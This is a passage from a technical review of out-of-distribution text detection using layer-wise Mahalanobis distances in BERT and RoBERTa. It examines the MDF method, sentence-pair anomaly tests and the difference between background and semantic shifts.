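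| Commonsense | prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs | 120 | 47.0* | 48.5* | 93.9 |

BERT's distances react only weakly to semantic oddities, though they are better than guessing on three of the five semantic sets. On the hamster and runway sentences, BERT's distance is close to chance, while RoBERTa's is right more than 90 percent of the time. The two models have the same number of layers, so a designer can't use the layer number alone to predict what a distance will respond to.

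Most of the sets are also small, and Li and colleagues dropped about 30 percent of the pairs from the comparison in the table because a changed word was missing from one of the models' vocabularies. RoBERTa's 75 percent on the lifted backpack is formally better than guessing, but it probably comes from about 20 pairs, and one such result among 12 commonsense comparisons across three models could easily be luck. Small sets also make it hard to show that there is no effect. With 30 pairs, a surprisal gap near zero has a standard error of about 0.18, so the data rule out a large gap but not a modest one.

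### What the distance has to take into account

Li and colleagues tested several variants of their method on BLiMP, using RoBERTa's second-to-last layer. With the full covariance matrix, the method judged 83.0 percent of pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 75.5 percent with a diagonal matrix, which gives each of the 768 numbers its own variance but ignores correlations, and to 75.2 percent with one shared variance, which is equivalent to Euclidean distance. Nearly all the improvement over Euclidean distance therefore came from the correlations. A word that is wrong in its context apparently produces an unusual combination of values more than an extreme value in any one of the numbers.

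A one-class SVM with the default settings reached at most 73.8 percent accuracy. Combining up to 16 Gaussians raised accuracy to at most 84.9 percent, a gain Li and colleagues considered too small to justify the longer training. Accuracy also depended on the reference texts. It was 84.0 percent with fiction and 79.5 percent with transcribed speech, perhaps because the vocabulary and grammar of fiction are closer to those of the test sentences.

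Scoring each sentence by its single most surprising token, instead of summing over all tokens, lowered accuracy from 83.0 to 77.3 percent, even though this method seems suited to sentences with one wrong word. A likely reason is that an ordinary but rare word elsewhere in the sentence can have the highest surprisal in both versions of the sentence. A wrong word may also change its neighbours' vectors, and only the sum includes those changes.

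### Low layers mostly track rare words

To measure the effect of rare words, Li and colleagues calculated the surprisal of every token in 5,000 new sentences from the same corpus. In the lower layers of all three models, surprisal depended strongly on how rare the token was, with rare tokens lying much farther from the centre of the Gaussian than common ones. This effect weakened towards the upper layers, although a small effect remained at the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa.

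Rare tokens get a low density partly because common words supply most of the tokens in any text, and so largely determine the Gaussian's mean and covariance. Li and colleagues found that rare tokens occupy a different region of the vector space, where this Gaussian's density is low. They couldn't explain why the effect fades in higher layers. When they plotted RoBERTa's vectors in two dimensions, rare and common tokens were still in separate regions at layer 10.

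Unusual words raise the distance most in layers near the bottom of the network, where word identity is also easiest to read with a probe. This is the best support for premise 3. It also means that an alarm from a low layer may reflect an unusual word in an otherwise ordinary request. In a detector for banking requests, a customer's unusual surname might raise the distance at layer 1 more than a request about football in everyday words would.

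Word rarity also complicates the sentence-pair results. If the odd sentence contains a rarer word than the ordinary one, the low layers will show a gap even if they contain no information about the anomaly. This might explain the early gap for "the pilot amazed the airplane" if the replacement verbs in that set are rarer than the originals, though designers of such experiments usually control for word frequency. Comparing the gap with the one at layer 0, where a token's vector doesn't depend on its neighbours, would help settle the question.

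Pairs that contain the same words in a different order avoid the problem. In one of the commonsense sets, the odd sentences swap "customer" and "waitress", so the customer serves the waitress. RoBERTa's distance identifies the odd sentences in this set no better than chance. The set contains only 44 pairs, but the result is a reason to suspect that distances depend more on which words a sentence contains than on who did what to whom.

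### Oddities the model registers and the distance misses

Distance fails most clearly on sentence pairs like the one about prosecutors and sheriffs. RoBERTa's word predictions favour the ordinary word in 93.9 percent of these pairs, but using its distance to pick out the unusual sentence works in only 48.5 percent. BERT's figures are almost the same, at 92.4 and 47.0 percent. The models have therefore learned that prosecutors usually accuse defendants, but replacing "prosecutors" with "sheriffs" doesn't move the vectors away from the normal region.

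Li and colleagues note two differences between the methods that could contribute. The distance adds up surprisal over the whole sentence, whereas the word prediction concerns one position. The word prediction also replaces the word in question with a mask token. To give "defendants" the higher probability, the model only has to encode at the masked position what kind of word should come there. When the actual word is visible, its vector doesn't have to be extreme even if the word fits poorly.

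Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that larger models do contain such information in a readable form. They used sentences such as "someone baked a cake inside a freezer", which is impossible, and "someone baked a cake inside a sigh", which is inconceivable because a sigh has no inside. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the vectors of matched sentences at the final full stop and averaged the differences to get a direction that separated the categories in new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories at least as well as the models' sentence probabilities did.

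The distinctions also emerged across layers in an order that fits the pattern in RoBERTa. Inconceivable events, which break a verb's or preposition's requirements as Li's semantic anomalies do, separated from the others first. Probable events then separated from impossible ones, and later from improbable ones. Improbable and impossible events separated from each other last. But Lepori's method needs labelled pairs to find each direction, and a detector built only from normal texts doesn't have them. The contrast with Li's commonsense results may also come partly from model size, since Lepori and colleagues got much less reliable results below 2 billion parameters, and RoBERTa-base is far smaller.

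Other tests with labelled examples also detect grammatical errors at lower layers than errors of meaning. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes had to tell ordinary sentences from ones with grammatical errors, or with conceptual errors such as "a cup adds air to a mixture" instead of "a whisk". Accuracy on grammar generally reached 95 percent of its maximum at a lower layer than accuracy on concepts.

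In *In Machina N400* (2025), Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou looked for signs of semantic anomaly in the layers of Phi-2, a 32-layer decoder. Their sentences followed one template, such as "the baker near the school bakes bread", with anomalous versions ending in a word like "sunlight" instead. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart only at layers 18 to 30, with a peak AUROC of 72.3 at layer 22. Lower layers may still carry a signal, because the classifier used only one number per layer, the average of all the values in the sentence's vectors, which discards almost everything a layer contains. The paper also found that the anomalous sentences varied along slightly more dimensions than the normal ones at layers 1 to 6.

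Li and colleagues suggest that language models use separate mechanisms to detect different types of anomaly. The distances alone can't establish this, because a single mechanism could produce gaps that begin at different depths. More recently, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) searched for such mechanisms in six decoders, from GPT-2 to a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and mostly failed to find them. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a small number of active features, and picked out the features that were more active in BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences.

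If these features specifically detected errors, switching them off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones almost unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena tested, only one showed all three effects with statistical significance, and only in GPT-2. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, switching off 15 features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. Hardy and Padó caution that the autoencoders may have missed the right features, or that the features may be spread over several layers. Still, the result doesn't support treating a large distance at a particular layer as a sign of one type of error.

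### Scanning the layers on whole collections of texts

Sentence pairs test one kind of oddity at a time, but a working detector has to tell whole collections of text apart. Xu and colleagues tested each layer of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base separately in their two test situations. One compared SST's film reviews with 500 texts from each of the four other collections, and the other compared 4,500 normal requests from CLINC150 with 1,000 that fit none of its intents.

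A separate one-class SVM for each layer, trained on that layer's vectors for the reference texts, scored the test texts. The table gives the AUROC at the best, second-best and worst of the 12 layers.

| Normal texts | Model and pooling | Best layer | Second-best layer | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT, [CLS] | 92.7 (layer 12) | 88.8 (layer 11) | 62.6 (layer 2) |
| Film reviews | BERT, mean | 81.7 (layer 12) | 67.5 (layer 3) | 50.7 (layer 9) |
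| Film reviews | RoBERTa, [CLS] | 89.8 (layer 12) | 88.8 (layer 11) | 62.9 (layer 3) |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa, mean | 87.8 (layer 12) | 71.0 (layer 1) | 67.2 (layers 5, 9) |
| Requests | BERT, [CLS] | 62.3 (layer 7) | 61.9 (layer 4) | 54.3 (layer 3) |
| Requests | BERT, mean | 64.6 (layer 1) | 63.0 (layer 7) | 55.4 (layer 10) |
| Requests | RoBERTa, [CLS] | 58.9 (layer 8) | 58.3 (layer 9) | 51.0 (layer 3) |
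| Requests | RoBERTa, mean | 59.9 (layer 2) | 58.5 (layers 1, 3) | 51.6 (layer 12) |

For film reviews, the last layer is best with both models and both kinds of pooling, often by a wide margin. For requests, every layer scores between 51 and 65, and the best one changes with the model and the pooling. Xu and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends on the dataset. They suggest that semantic features matter more for detecting some unusual texts, and syntax or vocabulary for others.

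Their first conclusion fits the table, but the linguistic explanation doesn't follow from it. With 5,500 test requests, the standard error of an AUROC near 50 is about 1 point, so the difference between 62.3 at layer 7 and 61.9 at layer 4 is within sampling error. Other differences are too large to be sampling error but are hard to explain linguistically. With BERT's [CLS] vector, the AUROC is 60.4 at layer 2, 54.3 at layer 3 and 61.9 at layer 4. Probes find that linguistic properties mostly rise and fall gradually, and no known property disappears at layer 3 and returns at layer 4. The one-class SVM's scores probably reflect some change in how the vectors are arranged, such as their spread or a few dominant numbers.

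Pooling causes a similar problem. On the same requests, the bottom layers detect unknown intents best with mean pooling, but the middle layers do best with the [CLS] vector. The first result would suggest that the requests are unusual mainly in vocabulary, and the second that they are unusual mainly in syntax, so we can't infer from the best layer which property is unusual.

The scoring method also partly explains the low scores. Ren and colleagues' class-wise Mahalanobis distance reached 75.48 on CLINC150 with frozen BERT, although it used the intent labels. Xu's combined detector, which uses Mahalanobis distances from all layers and no labels, also beats every single-layer result. Scoring each layer separately with Mahalanobis distance would therefore be a fairer test of which layers contain useful information.

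The scan gives only limited support to premise 4, that designers can't know the best layer in advance. With BERT's [CLS] vector, a designer who always used layer 12 would get the best score on film reviews and 61.5 on requests, 0.8 points below the best layer. The gap on requests is larger in the other three cases, between 4.4 and 8.3 points. But no choice of layer would make a useful detector, because all of these scores are too low.

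### Unusual in style or unusual for the task

A different distinction explains the two sets of results better than the layers do. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide a text's features into semantic features, which help to predict the label in some task, and background features, which don't. For a label *y*, background features *b* and semantic features *s*, they assume:

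*p*(*b* | *y*) = *p*(*b*), but *p*(*s* | *y*) ≠ *p*(*s*)

When the task is to judge whether a review is positive, "best" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift because it changes mainly the background. A semantic shift occurs when a text belongs to a class that the training data didn't include, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. Whether a feature is semantic depends on the task. The topic of a text is background for judging sentiment but semantic for sorting news by category. This meaning of "semantic" differs from the one in Li's semantic anomalies.

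Arora and colleagues compared two detectors on 14 pairs of collections. One measured how improbable each text was under a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the normal texts. The other used the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier trained on the labels. The table gives the AUROC for some pairs.

| Normal texts | Unusual texts | Shift | GPT-2 probability | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | background | 97.9 | 66.2 |
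| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Five news categories | Other news categories | semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four types of Wikipedia entry | Other types | semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |

The text's probability was the better signal in 11 of the 12 background shifts, and the classifier's confidence was better in both semantic shifts. A classifier estimates *p*(*y* | text), in which the background features cancel out if they are independent of the label, so a background shift may not change its confidence. A text's probability depends on all its features, so a difference in the few that matter to the task can have little effect on it.

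A Mahalanobis distance without labels also estimates how probable a text is, and a one-class SVM fits a boundary around the region where normal texts are common. Both should therefore resemble the GPT-2 detector more than the classifier. Xu's two situations fit this prediction. Film reviews and image captions differ in almost every background feature, while an unknown intent differs from the known ones mainly in what the user wants. Scores for the requests range from 51 to 65, close to the 60.2 that GPT-2 scored on new news categories. If this explanation is right, adding layers without labels will help only if they make the intent a larger part of the distance.

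Arora and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on examples from both collections, using only word counts, and it separated short film reviews from business reviews with an AUROC of 99.8. Vocabulary alone is enough to tell some collections apart, so success on this kind of test is no evidence that a detector responds to syntax or meaning. This is a problem for premise 2, which assumes that unusual inputs differ in several linguistic properties. Arora's distinction shows that unusual texts come in different kinds, but it defines those kinds by their relation to a task, and neither corresponds to a particular layer.

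A probability-based detector failed completely on one of their harder tests, which used an existing set of altered sentence pairs from an inference test. The first sentence of each pair had "and true is true" added to it five times. GPT-2 usually assigned the altered texts a higher probability than normal ones, because repetition makes each new phrase easier to predict, and the AUROC fell to 19.6. A text that looks strange to people can therefore get a score that marks it as extremely normal. This weakness needn't affect distances between BERT's vectors, which come from a different model and measure something other than word probability.

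A shift can also be easy to detect but harmless. Arora's sentiment classifier correctly classified 94.4 percent of the business reviews, a slightly higher share than for the film reviews it was trained for. Flagging the business reviews would have prevented few errors.

### From matched pairs to a working detector

Even the clear results in RoBERTa don't transfer directly to a detector. Li's test pairs each odd sentence with a closely matched ordinary one, and subtracting one surprisal from the other cancels the effects of topic, length and most of the words. A detector has to compare a new text with normal texts in general, which differ from it in topic, length and wording.

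Suppose a wrong word raises a sentence's surprisal by 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 40. The surprisal gap is then 1, and the sentence with the wrong word has the higher surprisal in 84 percent of pairs. But if surprisal varies with a standard deviation of 200 among both ordinary and odd sentences, the AUROC for telling odd sentences from unrelated ordinary ones is only about 56 percent. These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs with real models.

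*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used sentence probabilities to compare plausible sentences, such as "the nanny tutored the boy", with less plausible versions, such as "the boy tutored the nanny". RoBERTa gave the plausible version a higher score in 78 percent of pairs, and BERT did in 77 percent. But BERT's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.95, so they depended mostly on which words the sentence contained. Across five language models, the average scores of plausible and implausible sentences differed by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for people's ratings. The scores overlapped too much for any single threshold to separate the two groups well.

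The evidence therefore supports premise 3 well for rare words, which raise the distance most in the low layers of all three models that Li's group tested. The support is partial for wrong word forms. They produce large gaps in all three models, but probes can detect inflection at almost every layer, so the premise doesn't explain why RoBERTa's gap begins at layers 3 to 4. For words with the wrong meaning, the predicted rise in the upper layers is clear only in RoBERTa. The premise mostly fails for implausible events, whose oddity shows up in the models' predictions but not in their distances.

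A stronger test would insert Li's anomalies into varied texts and measure, at every layer, how well the distance separates the altered texts from unrelated normal ones. It would also need to use the pooled vectors that detectors normally use, whereas Li's group added up the distances of individual tokens.

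## Turning the distances from all layers into one feature vector

A detector that uses every layer has to turn 12 vectors per text into a single anomaly score. Xu and colleagues measure the squared Mahalanobis distance at each layer and give the 12 distances, which they call Mahalanobis distance features (MDF), to a one-class SVM. On requests to digital assistants, MDF did far better than any single layer they tested, but the single-layer detectors also measured distance differently.

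### From one large ellipsoid to twelve distances

The derivation starts by joining a text's vectors from layers 1 to 12 (omitting layer 0) into one vector Φ of 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers. The goal is to find a region of this 9,216-dimensional space that contains most of the reference texts, so that the detector can flag any text outside it.

An older method, support vector data description, uses a sphere as the region. Xu and colleagues use an ellipsoid, because normal texts vary more in some directions than in others. If *c* is its centre and the matrix Σ describes its shape, a text is inside when:

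(Φ − *c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Φ − *c*) ≤ *R*²

Some reference texts may fall outside, at a cost. Text *i* has a slack *ξ*(*i*), which is zero if the text is inside and otherwise measures how far it exceeds *R*². The method looks for the *c*, Σ and *R* that minimize:

*R*² + [*ξ*(1) + … + *ξ*(*n*)] / (*νn*)

The setting *ν*, between 0 and 1, controls the trade-off. A small *ν* penalizes slack heavily, so the ellipsoid stretches to include nearly all the reference texts.

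Finding Σ is impractical because a symmetric 9,216 × 9,216 matrix has about 42.5 million distinct entries. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that Σ is block-diagonal, with one 768 × 768 block for each layer and zeros everywhere else, which leaves about 3.5 million distinct entries. The squared distance over all layers is then the sum of 12 squared distances, one per layer.

They don't search for the centres and blocks either. They use each layer's mean and covariance over the reference texts, and divide each covariance matrix by an unknown number *w*(*k*). Let *M*(*u*, *k*) be the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance of text *u* at layer *k*. The anomaly score becomes:

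*w*(1)·*M*(*u*, 1) + *w*(2)·*M*(*u*, 2) + … + *w*(12)·*M*(*u*, 12)

Only the 12 weights and the threshold are left to learn. Training the SVM takes little compute because it works with 12 numbers per text instead of 768 or 9,216.

### What the block assumption discards

The zeros outside the blocks remove all information about how one layer's vector varies with another's. Neighbouring layers overlap heavily, so this is a large simplification.

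Suppose there are only two layers with one number each, and both numbers have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Text P has the values (2, 2) and text Q has (2, −2). For both texts, the squared distance is 4 at each layer, so the block-diagonal total is 8. With the full covariance matrix, P's squared distance is 4.2 and Q's is 80. Q's is much larger because its values deviate in opposite directions, which almost never happens in normal text. P's values deviate in the same direction, as we would expect when one layer is largely a copy of the other.

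Distances computed under the block assumption therefore count P's single deviation twice and do not reflect what is unusual about Q. No later step can correct this, because the layer distance vector is (4, 4) for both texts.

The full matrix wasn't a realistic alternative, though. Inverting it takes at least 9,217 reference texts, and there are only 8,544 film reviews to use as references, according to *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the MDF experiments. A pseudo-inverse, the usual substitute, would normally put every reference text at exactly the same distance from the centre. The 15,000 requests in CLINC150 are enough to invert the matrix but not to estimate it well. If the vectors were Gaussian, the average squared distance would be about 23,900 for new normal requests, compared with 9,200 for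 the reference requests.

### How a one-class SVM chooses the weights

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, introduced the one-class SVM as a way to find a region that contains most of the data without estimating a full probability density. It looks for a flat boundary that separates the data from the origin, the point where every number is zero, and places the boundary as far from the origin as it can. In its linear form, with *M*(*i*) standing for the 12 distances of reference text *i*, it minimizes:

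½‖*v*‖² − *ρ* + [*ξ*(1) + … + *ξ*(*n*)] / (*νn*), subject to *v*·*M*(*i*) ≥ *ρ* − *ξ*(*i*) and *ξ*(*i*) ≥ 0

Here *v* holds the weights and *ρ* sets the position of the boundary. At most a share *ν* of the reference texts can fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and at least a share *ν* are support vectors, the texts that determine it. In one of Schölkopf's two-dimensional tests with *ν* = 0.1, 3 percent of the points fell outside the region and 24 percent were support vectors.

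A kernel, a function that compares two inputs, can replace the dot product and give the boundary a curved shape. Xu and colleagues describe their final step as a one-class SVM with a linear kernel, but the problem they print is different. It minimizes:

½‖*w*‖² + *R*² + [*ξ*(1) + … + *ξ*(*n*)] / (*νn*), subject to *w*·*M*(*i*) ≤ *R*² + *ξ*(*i*) and *ξ*(*i*) ≥ 0

Every term in the first part is zero or positive, and setting all the weights, *R* and the slacks to zero satisfies every constraint. The minimum is therefore zero, and the resulting detector gives every text a score of 0. The original ellipsoid problem has a similar flaw. Nothing limits the size of Σ, so making it larger shrinks all the distances towards zero.

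The printed problem matches the one-class SVM only if *R*² can be negative. Replacing *R*² with −*ρ* and *w* with −*v* then makes the two problems identical. The origin represents a text at the centre of every layer, which is the most typical text possible. A linear one-class SVM separates the data from the origin, so it accepts texts with large distances and rejects those with small ones, the opposite of what a detector should do. A programmer therefore has to reverse the output and treat a larger *v*·*M*(*u*) as more unusual.

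The scores reported for MDF are far above 50, so Xu's program must either have reversed the output or solved a somewhat different problem. The instructions in the paper's code repository, *BERT-unsupervised-OOD* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021), don't show which, because they give the commands for running MDF and the two training steps but no kernel, value of *ν* or sign convention.

### What the weights depend on

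Xu and colleagues write that their method can "automatically decide which layers' features are important". The solution of the one-class SVM allows a check of this statement, because its weights are an average of the reference texts' own distance vectors:

*v* = *α*(1)·*M*(1) + … + *α*(*n*)·*M*(*n*)

The numbers *α*(*i*) add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and 1/(*νn*). Schölkopf and colleagues note that only one solution remains as *ν* approaches 1, in which every *α*(*i*) is at its upper limit. At *ν* = 1 that limit is 1/*n*, so the weight of each layer is the average squared distance of the reference texts at that layer.

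This average is the same at every layer. If *z*(*i*) is a reference text's vector at some layer, *μ* the mean and *C* the covariance matrix, computed here with *n* − 1 in the denominator as Xu and colleagues do, then:

average of (*z*(*i*) − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z*(*i*) − *μ*) = trace(*C*⁻¹*C*) × (*n* − 1)/*n* = 768(*n* − 1)/*n*

*C*⁻¹*C* is the identity matrix, which has 768 ones on its diagonal, so its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is 768. With 15,000 reference texts, the average is 767.95 at all 12 layers. At *ν* = 1, MDF therefore gives all layers equal weight and amounts to adding up the 12 squared distances.

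With a smaller *ν*, the weights can differ between layers. The support vectors are the texts nearest the origin, so *v* is roughly the average distance vector of the most typical fraction *ν* of the reference texts. Suppose *ν* is 0.1 and the distances follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 39 at one layer and 200 at another. If the same texts have the smallest distances at both layers, the first layer gets a weight of about 700 and the second about 420. The first layer gets more weight because the distances of normal texts vary less there.

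Another repair, closer to the original ellipsoid, would be to require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and keep the rest of the printed problem. At *ν* = 1 the layers would again get equal weight. At smaller values of *ν*, the optimization would select weights that keep the scores of the most extreme normal texts low. This is a sensible way to limit false alarms, since it reduces the influence of layers where a few normal texts lie very far out.

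With either repair, the weights depend only on how much normal texts vary at each layer. A layer could be the best one for detecting unknown intents and still get a low weight, and the reference texts alone couldn't be used to find the mistake. MDF does put all the layers on the same scale before adding them up, so a layer with longer vectors doesn't dominate the total.

### An example with three layers

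Adding up the distances can hide their pattern across layers. Suppose a model has three layers, and at each layer the distances of normal texts average about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the distances at any two layers is 0.9. The table compares three unusual texts with a fairly ordinary one. The last column gives the squared Mahalanobis distance of each text's vector of three distances from the vectors of normal texts.

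| Text | Distances at layers 1, 2 and 3 | Sum | Squared distance of the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130, 100, 100 | 330 | 61.1 |
| B | 100, 100, 130 | 330 | 61.1 |
| C | 115, 100, 85 | 300 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary text | 115, 115, 115 | 345 | 2.4 |

If the distances are Gaussian, the threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal texts is 348 for the sum and 7.8 for the whole-vector distance. The sum misses all three unusual texts and gives them lower scores than the ordinary one. The whole-vector distance detects them because normal texts hardly ever have distances that differ so much between layers.

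A and B also have the same sum, although their totals may be high for very different reasons. A rare word mostly raises the distance in the low layers, as in A, while a word with the wrong meaning raised it mainly in RoBERTa's upper layers, which would look more like B. The whole-vector score is the same for A and B too, so anyone who wants to know why the detector flagged a text has to look at the three distances.

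Unequal weights wouldn't solve the problem with C. A linear detector could flag C by giving layer 1 more weight than layer 3, but that would lower the score of its mirror image, (85, 100, 115). A linear one-class SVM on distance vectors always has positive weights, so an unusually small distance at any layer counts as a sign that the text is normal.

Fitting a second Gaussian to the distance vectors takes little compute, since a covariance matrix for 12 layers has only 78 distinct entries. The designer should fit it on normal texts that weren't used for the first set of Gaussians. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel could also learn a region around the distance vectors of normal texts.

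How much this helps depends on the correlation between the layers and on whether real unusual texts produce patterns like A, B and C. If the three layers varied independently, the sum would catch A and B at the same false-alarm rate, and the whole-vector distance would miss C.

### When adding layers helps

The correlation between layers affects the simple sum as well. Suppose the squared distance of normal texts has a standard deviation of 39 at each of 12 layers, which is the value for Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. If an unusual property raises the distance by 100 at only one layer, the AUROC at that layer is 96. Summing all 12 distances adds variation from the other 11 layers but no signal, so the AUROC falls to 70 if the layers vary independently and to 56 if they are perfectly correlated.

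If the property instead raises the distance by 100 at every layer, the sum separates normal from unusual texts almost perfectly when the layers are independent, but does exactly as well as one layer when they are perfectly correlated.

The argument for using every layer assumes that different unusual inputs show up at different layers, but a plain sum of the distances does worst in that case. MDF is better suited to texts that are mildly unusual at many layers.

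### Results on film reviews and requests

Xu and colleagues compared MDF with several other ways of preparing the input for a one-class SVM. One baseline is the best result from their scan of single layers. Two others merge a text's 12 vectors into one by taking the average or the largest value of each of the 768 numbers. The Euclidean version replaces MDF's distances with straight-line distances. MDF uses mean pooling at each layer. The table gives the AUROC without further training of the models.

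| Input to the one-class SVM | Film reviews, BERT | Film reviews, RoBERTa | Requests, BERT | Requests, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 92.7 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| Average of the layers' vectors | 81.8 | 91.0 | 62.9 | 57.1 |
| Largest values across layers | 67.2 | 93.2 | 63.0 | 54.9 |
| 12 Euclidean distances | 90.1 | 99.5 | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| 12 squared Mahalanobis distances (MDF) | 93.3 | 99.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 |

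MDF is the best method in all four columns. Xu and colleagues report that it beats the best single layer by 7.1 points on film reviews and 14.0 on requests, but these figures compare MDF on RoBERTa with a single layer of BERT. When the model stays the same, the gains are 0.6 and 12.1 points for BERT and 10.0 and 18.7 for RoBERTa.

The small gain for BERT on film reviews is partly due to a change in pooling. The best single layer used the [CLS] vector, while MDF uses mean pooling. With mean pooling, the best single layer scored 81.7, so the gain would be 11.6 points. Xu and colleagues also picked the best layer by looking at the test results, which someone building a detector couldn't do, so the baseline has an unrealistic advantage.

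They also give examples from the requests, calling a text unusual if its score is in the top quarter and normal if it is in the bottom quarter. MDF correctly flagged a question about solving algebraic equations that the single-layer detector accepted. Xu and colleagues suggest that the single layer had responded to the familiar opening "can you tell me how to". But a detector based only on word counts also flagged the question, so its words alone may have been enough to identify it as unusual. All three methods accepted a question about which oil is best for chicken, perhaps because the normal requests include several about cooking chicken.

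### Better scaling or more layers

MDF uses all the layers and measures distance with a covariance matrix, while the single-layer baselines give the raw vectors to the SVM. The gain could come from either difference.

On requests, the results suggest that the improvement comes mainly from the scaling. With BERT, Euclidean distances from all 12 layers scored 55.3, about as low as the worst single layer. Switching to Mahalanobis distances from the same layers raised the score by 21.4 points. In Li and colleagues' sentence-pair tests, using the full covariance matrix also clearly improved accuracy at a single layer of RoBERTa.

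The ranking of the two models supports the same explanation. BERT's best single layer beat RoBERTa's in both situations, but RoBERTa did better with MDF. Xu and colleagues guess that BERT's raw vectors have an advantage because its next-sentence task trained the [CLS] vector directly. That can't be the only reason, because BERT also does better with mean pooling on requests. RoBERTa's vectors may contain the useful information in directions where normal texts vary little, which a detector misses unless it rescales those directions.

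For film reviews, the scaling made much less difference. With RoBERTa, Euclidean distances already reached 99.5, compared with 89.8 for the best single layer. This improvement of nearly 10 points could come from the extra layers or from giving the SVM distances instead of raw vectors.

Even the comparison between Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances mixes two effects. Mahalanobis distance rescales the directions within each layer, and it also gives every layer the same average distance. With Euclidean distances, the layers with the largest spread dominate the total. Dividing each layer's Euclidean distance by its average over the reference texts would show how much of the 21.4 points comes from balancing the layers alone.

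The most important missing result is the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance at each layer separately, with the same model, texts and pooling. Computing it would require no further training, because MDF already calculates those 12 distances. If the best single layer reached about 76 on the requests with BERT, the other 11 would add almost nothing, but if it reached only 65, combining the layers would account for most of the gain. A fair test would also include a layer chosen in advance, such as layer 12.

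Two other studies come close to this comparison. Ren and colleagues' class-wise distance on frozen BERT came within 1.2 points of MDF on the requests, but it used the intent labels. *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without any In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used no labels and only the last layer. It averaged that layer's token vectors for each text and fitted a single Gaussian to the averages, which ranks texts in the same order as the label-free Mahalanobis distance.

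One of their datasets, ROSTD, contains normal requests to a digital assistant and a set of unusual ones. Without any training on those requests, the last-layer Gaussian had an AUROC of 99.77. MDF reached 97.71 when Wu and colleagues tested it on ROSTD, even after training on the normal requests. A single layer can therefore be enough on some datasets. But Jin's encoder was a version of RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million parameters, that its developers had trained further to compare the meanings of sentences. Wu's was BERT-base, so the difference in AUROC may have nothing to do with the number of layers.

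### Training the model on normal texts

Xu and colleagues also tested two ways to adapt the model before measuring distances. Neither needs labels or examples of the unusual texts in the test.

In-domain masked language modelling (IMLM) continues BERT's original gap-filling task on the reference texts. This is meant to bring the model's vectors for normal texts closer together. Binary classification with an auxiliary dataset (BCAD) trains the model to distinguish the reference texts from an equal number of sentences from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. It adds a classification layer and trains it together with all the other layers. When Xu and colleagues use both methods, they apply IMLM first.

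| Training before MDF | Film reviews, BERT | Film reviews, RoBERTa | Requests, BERT | Requests, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 99.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| IMLM | 93.6 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
| BCAD | 97.0 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| IMLM, then BCAD | 98.1 | 99.9 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

Together, the two steps add 5.4 points for BERT on requests and 5.8 for RoBERTa. IMLM alone adds at most 1.5 points in any column. BCAD helps BERT much more, although it slightly lowers RoBERTa's score on film reviews, which was already close to 100.

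BCAD only loosely meets the assumption that only normal texts are available, because it uses public sentences as stand-ins for unusual ones. Xu and colleagues argue that these sentences provide no information about the unusual texts in the test. The classifier's confidence was indeed a weak detector, with an AUROC of 68.3 for BERT and 62.1 for RoBERTa on requests to a digital assistant. An odd request still looks much more like a normal request than like a sentence from an encyclopedia. The benefit for MDF must therefore come from changes in the layers' vectors, perhaps because the model learns to represent what the reference texts have in common.

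Jin and colleagues tested gap-filling training with their last-layer Gaussian. The AUROC rose from 73.07 to 78.59 on questions from a programming forum and from 82.93 to 84.32 on snippets from web searches. It also rose from 94.09 to 94.76 on SNIPS, another set of requests, but that gain is small compared with the variation between test splits, and the encoder changed too. On ROSTD, the AUROC fell from 99.77 to 99.29.

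Their own training method had a larger effect. It clusters the normal texts without labels and trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two slightly different versions of the same text. This raised the last-layer AUROC to 83.65 on the forum questions and 94.70 on the search snippets, using an encoder with only 66 million parameters. However, they tuned the number of clusters on validation data that included unusual texts for at least some of the datasets.

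### How MDF compares with word prediction

Wu and colleagues re-ran MDF with IMLM on BERT, using Xu's published code. They got 77.46 on requests, almost the same as the original 77.8, and 96.79 on film reviews, about 3 points higher than the original 93.6. Differences of a few points between methods on the film reviews may therefore come from training or setup details.

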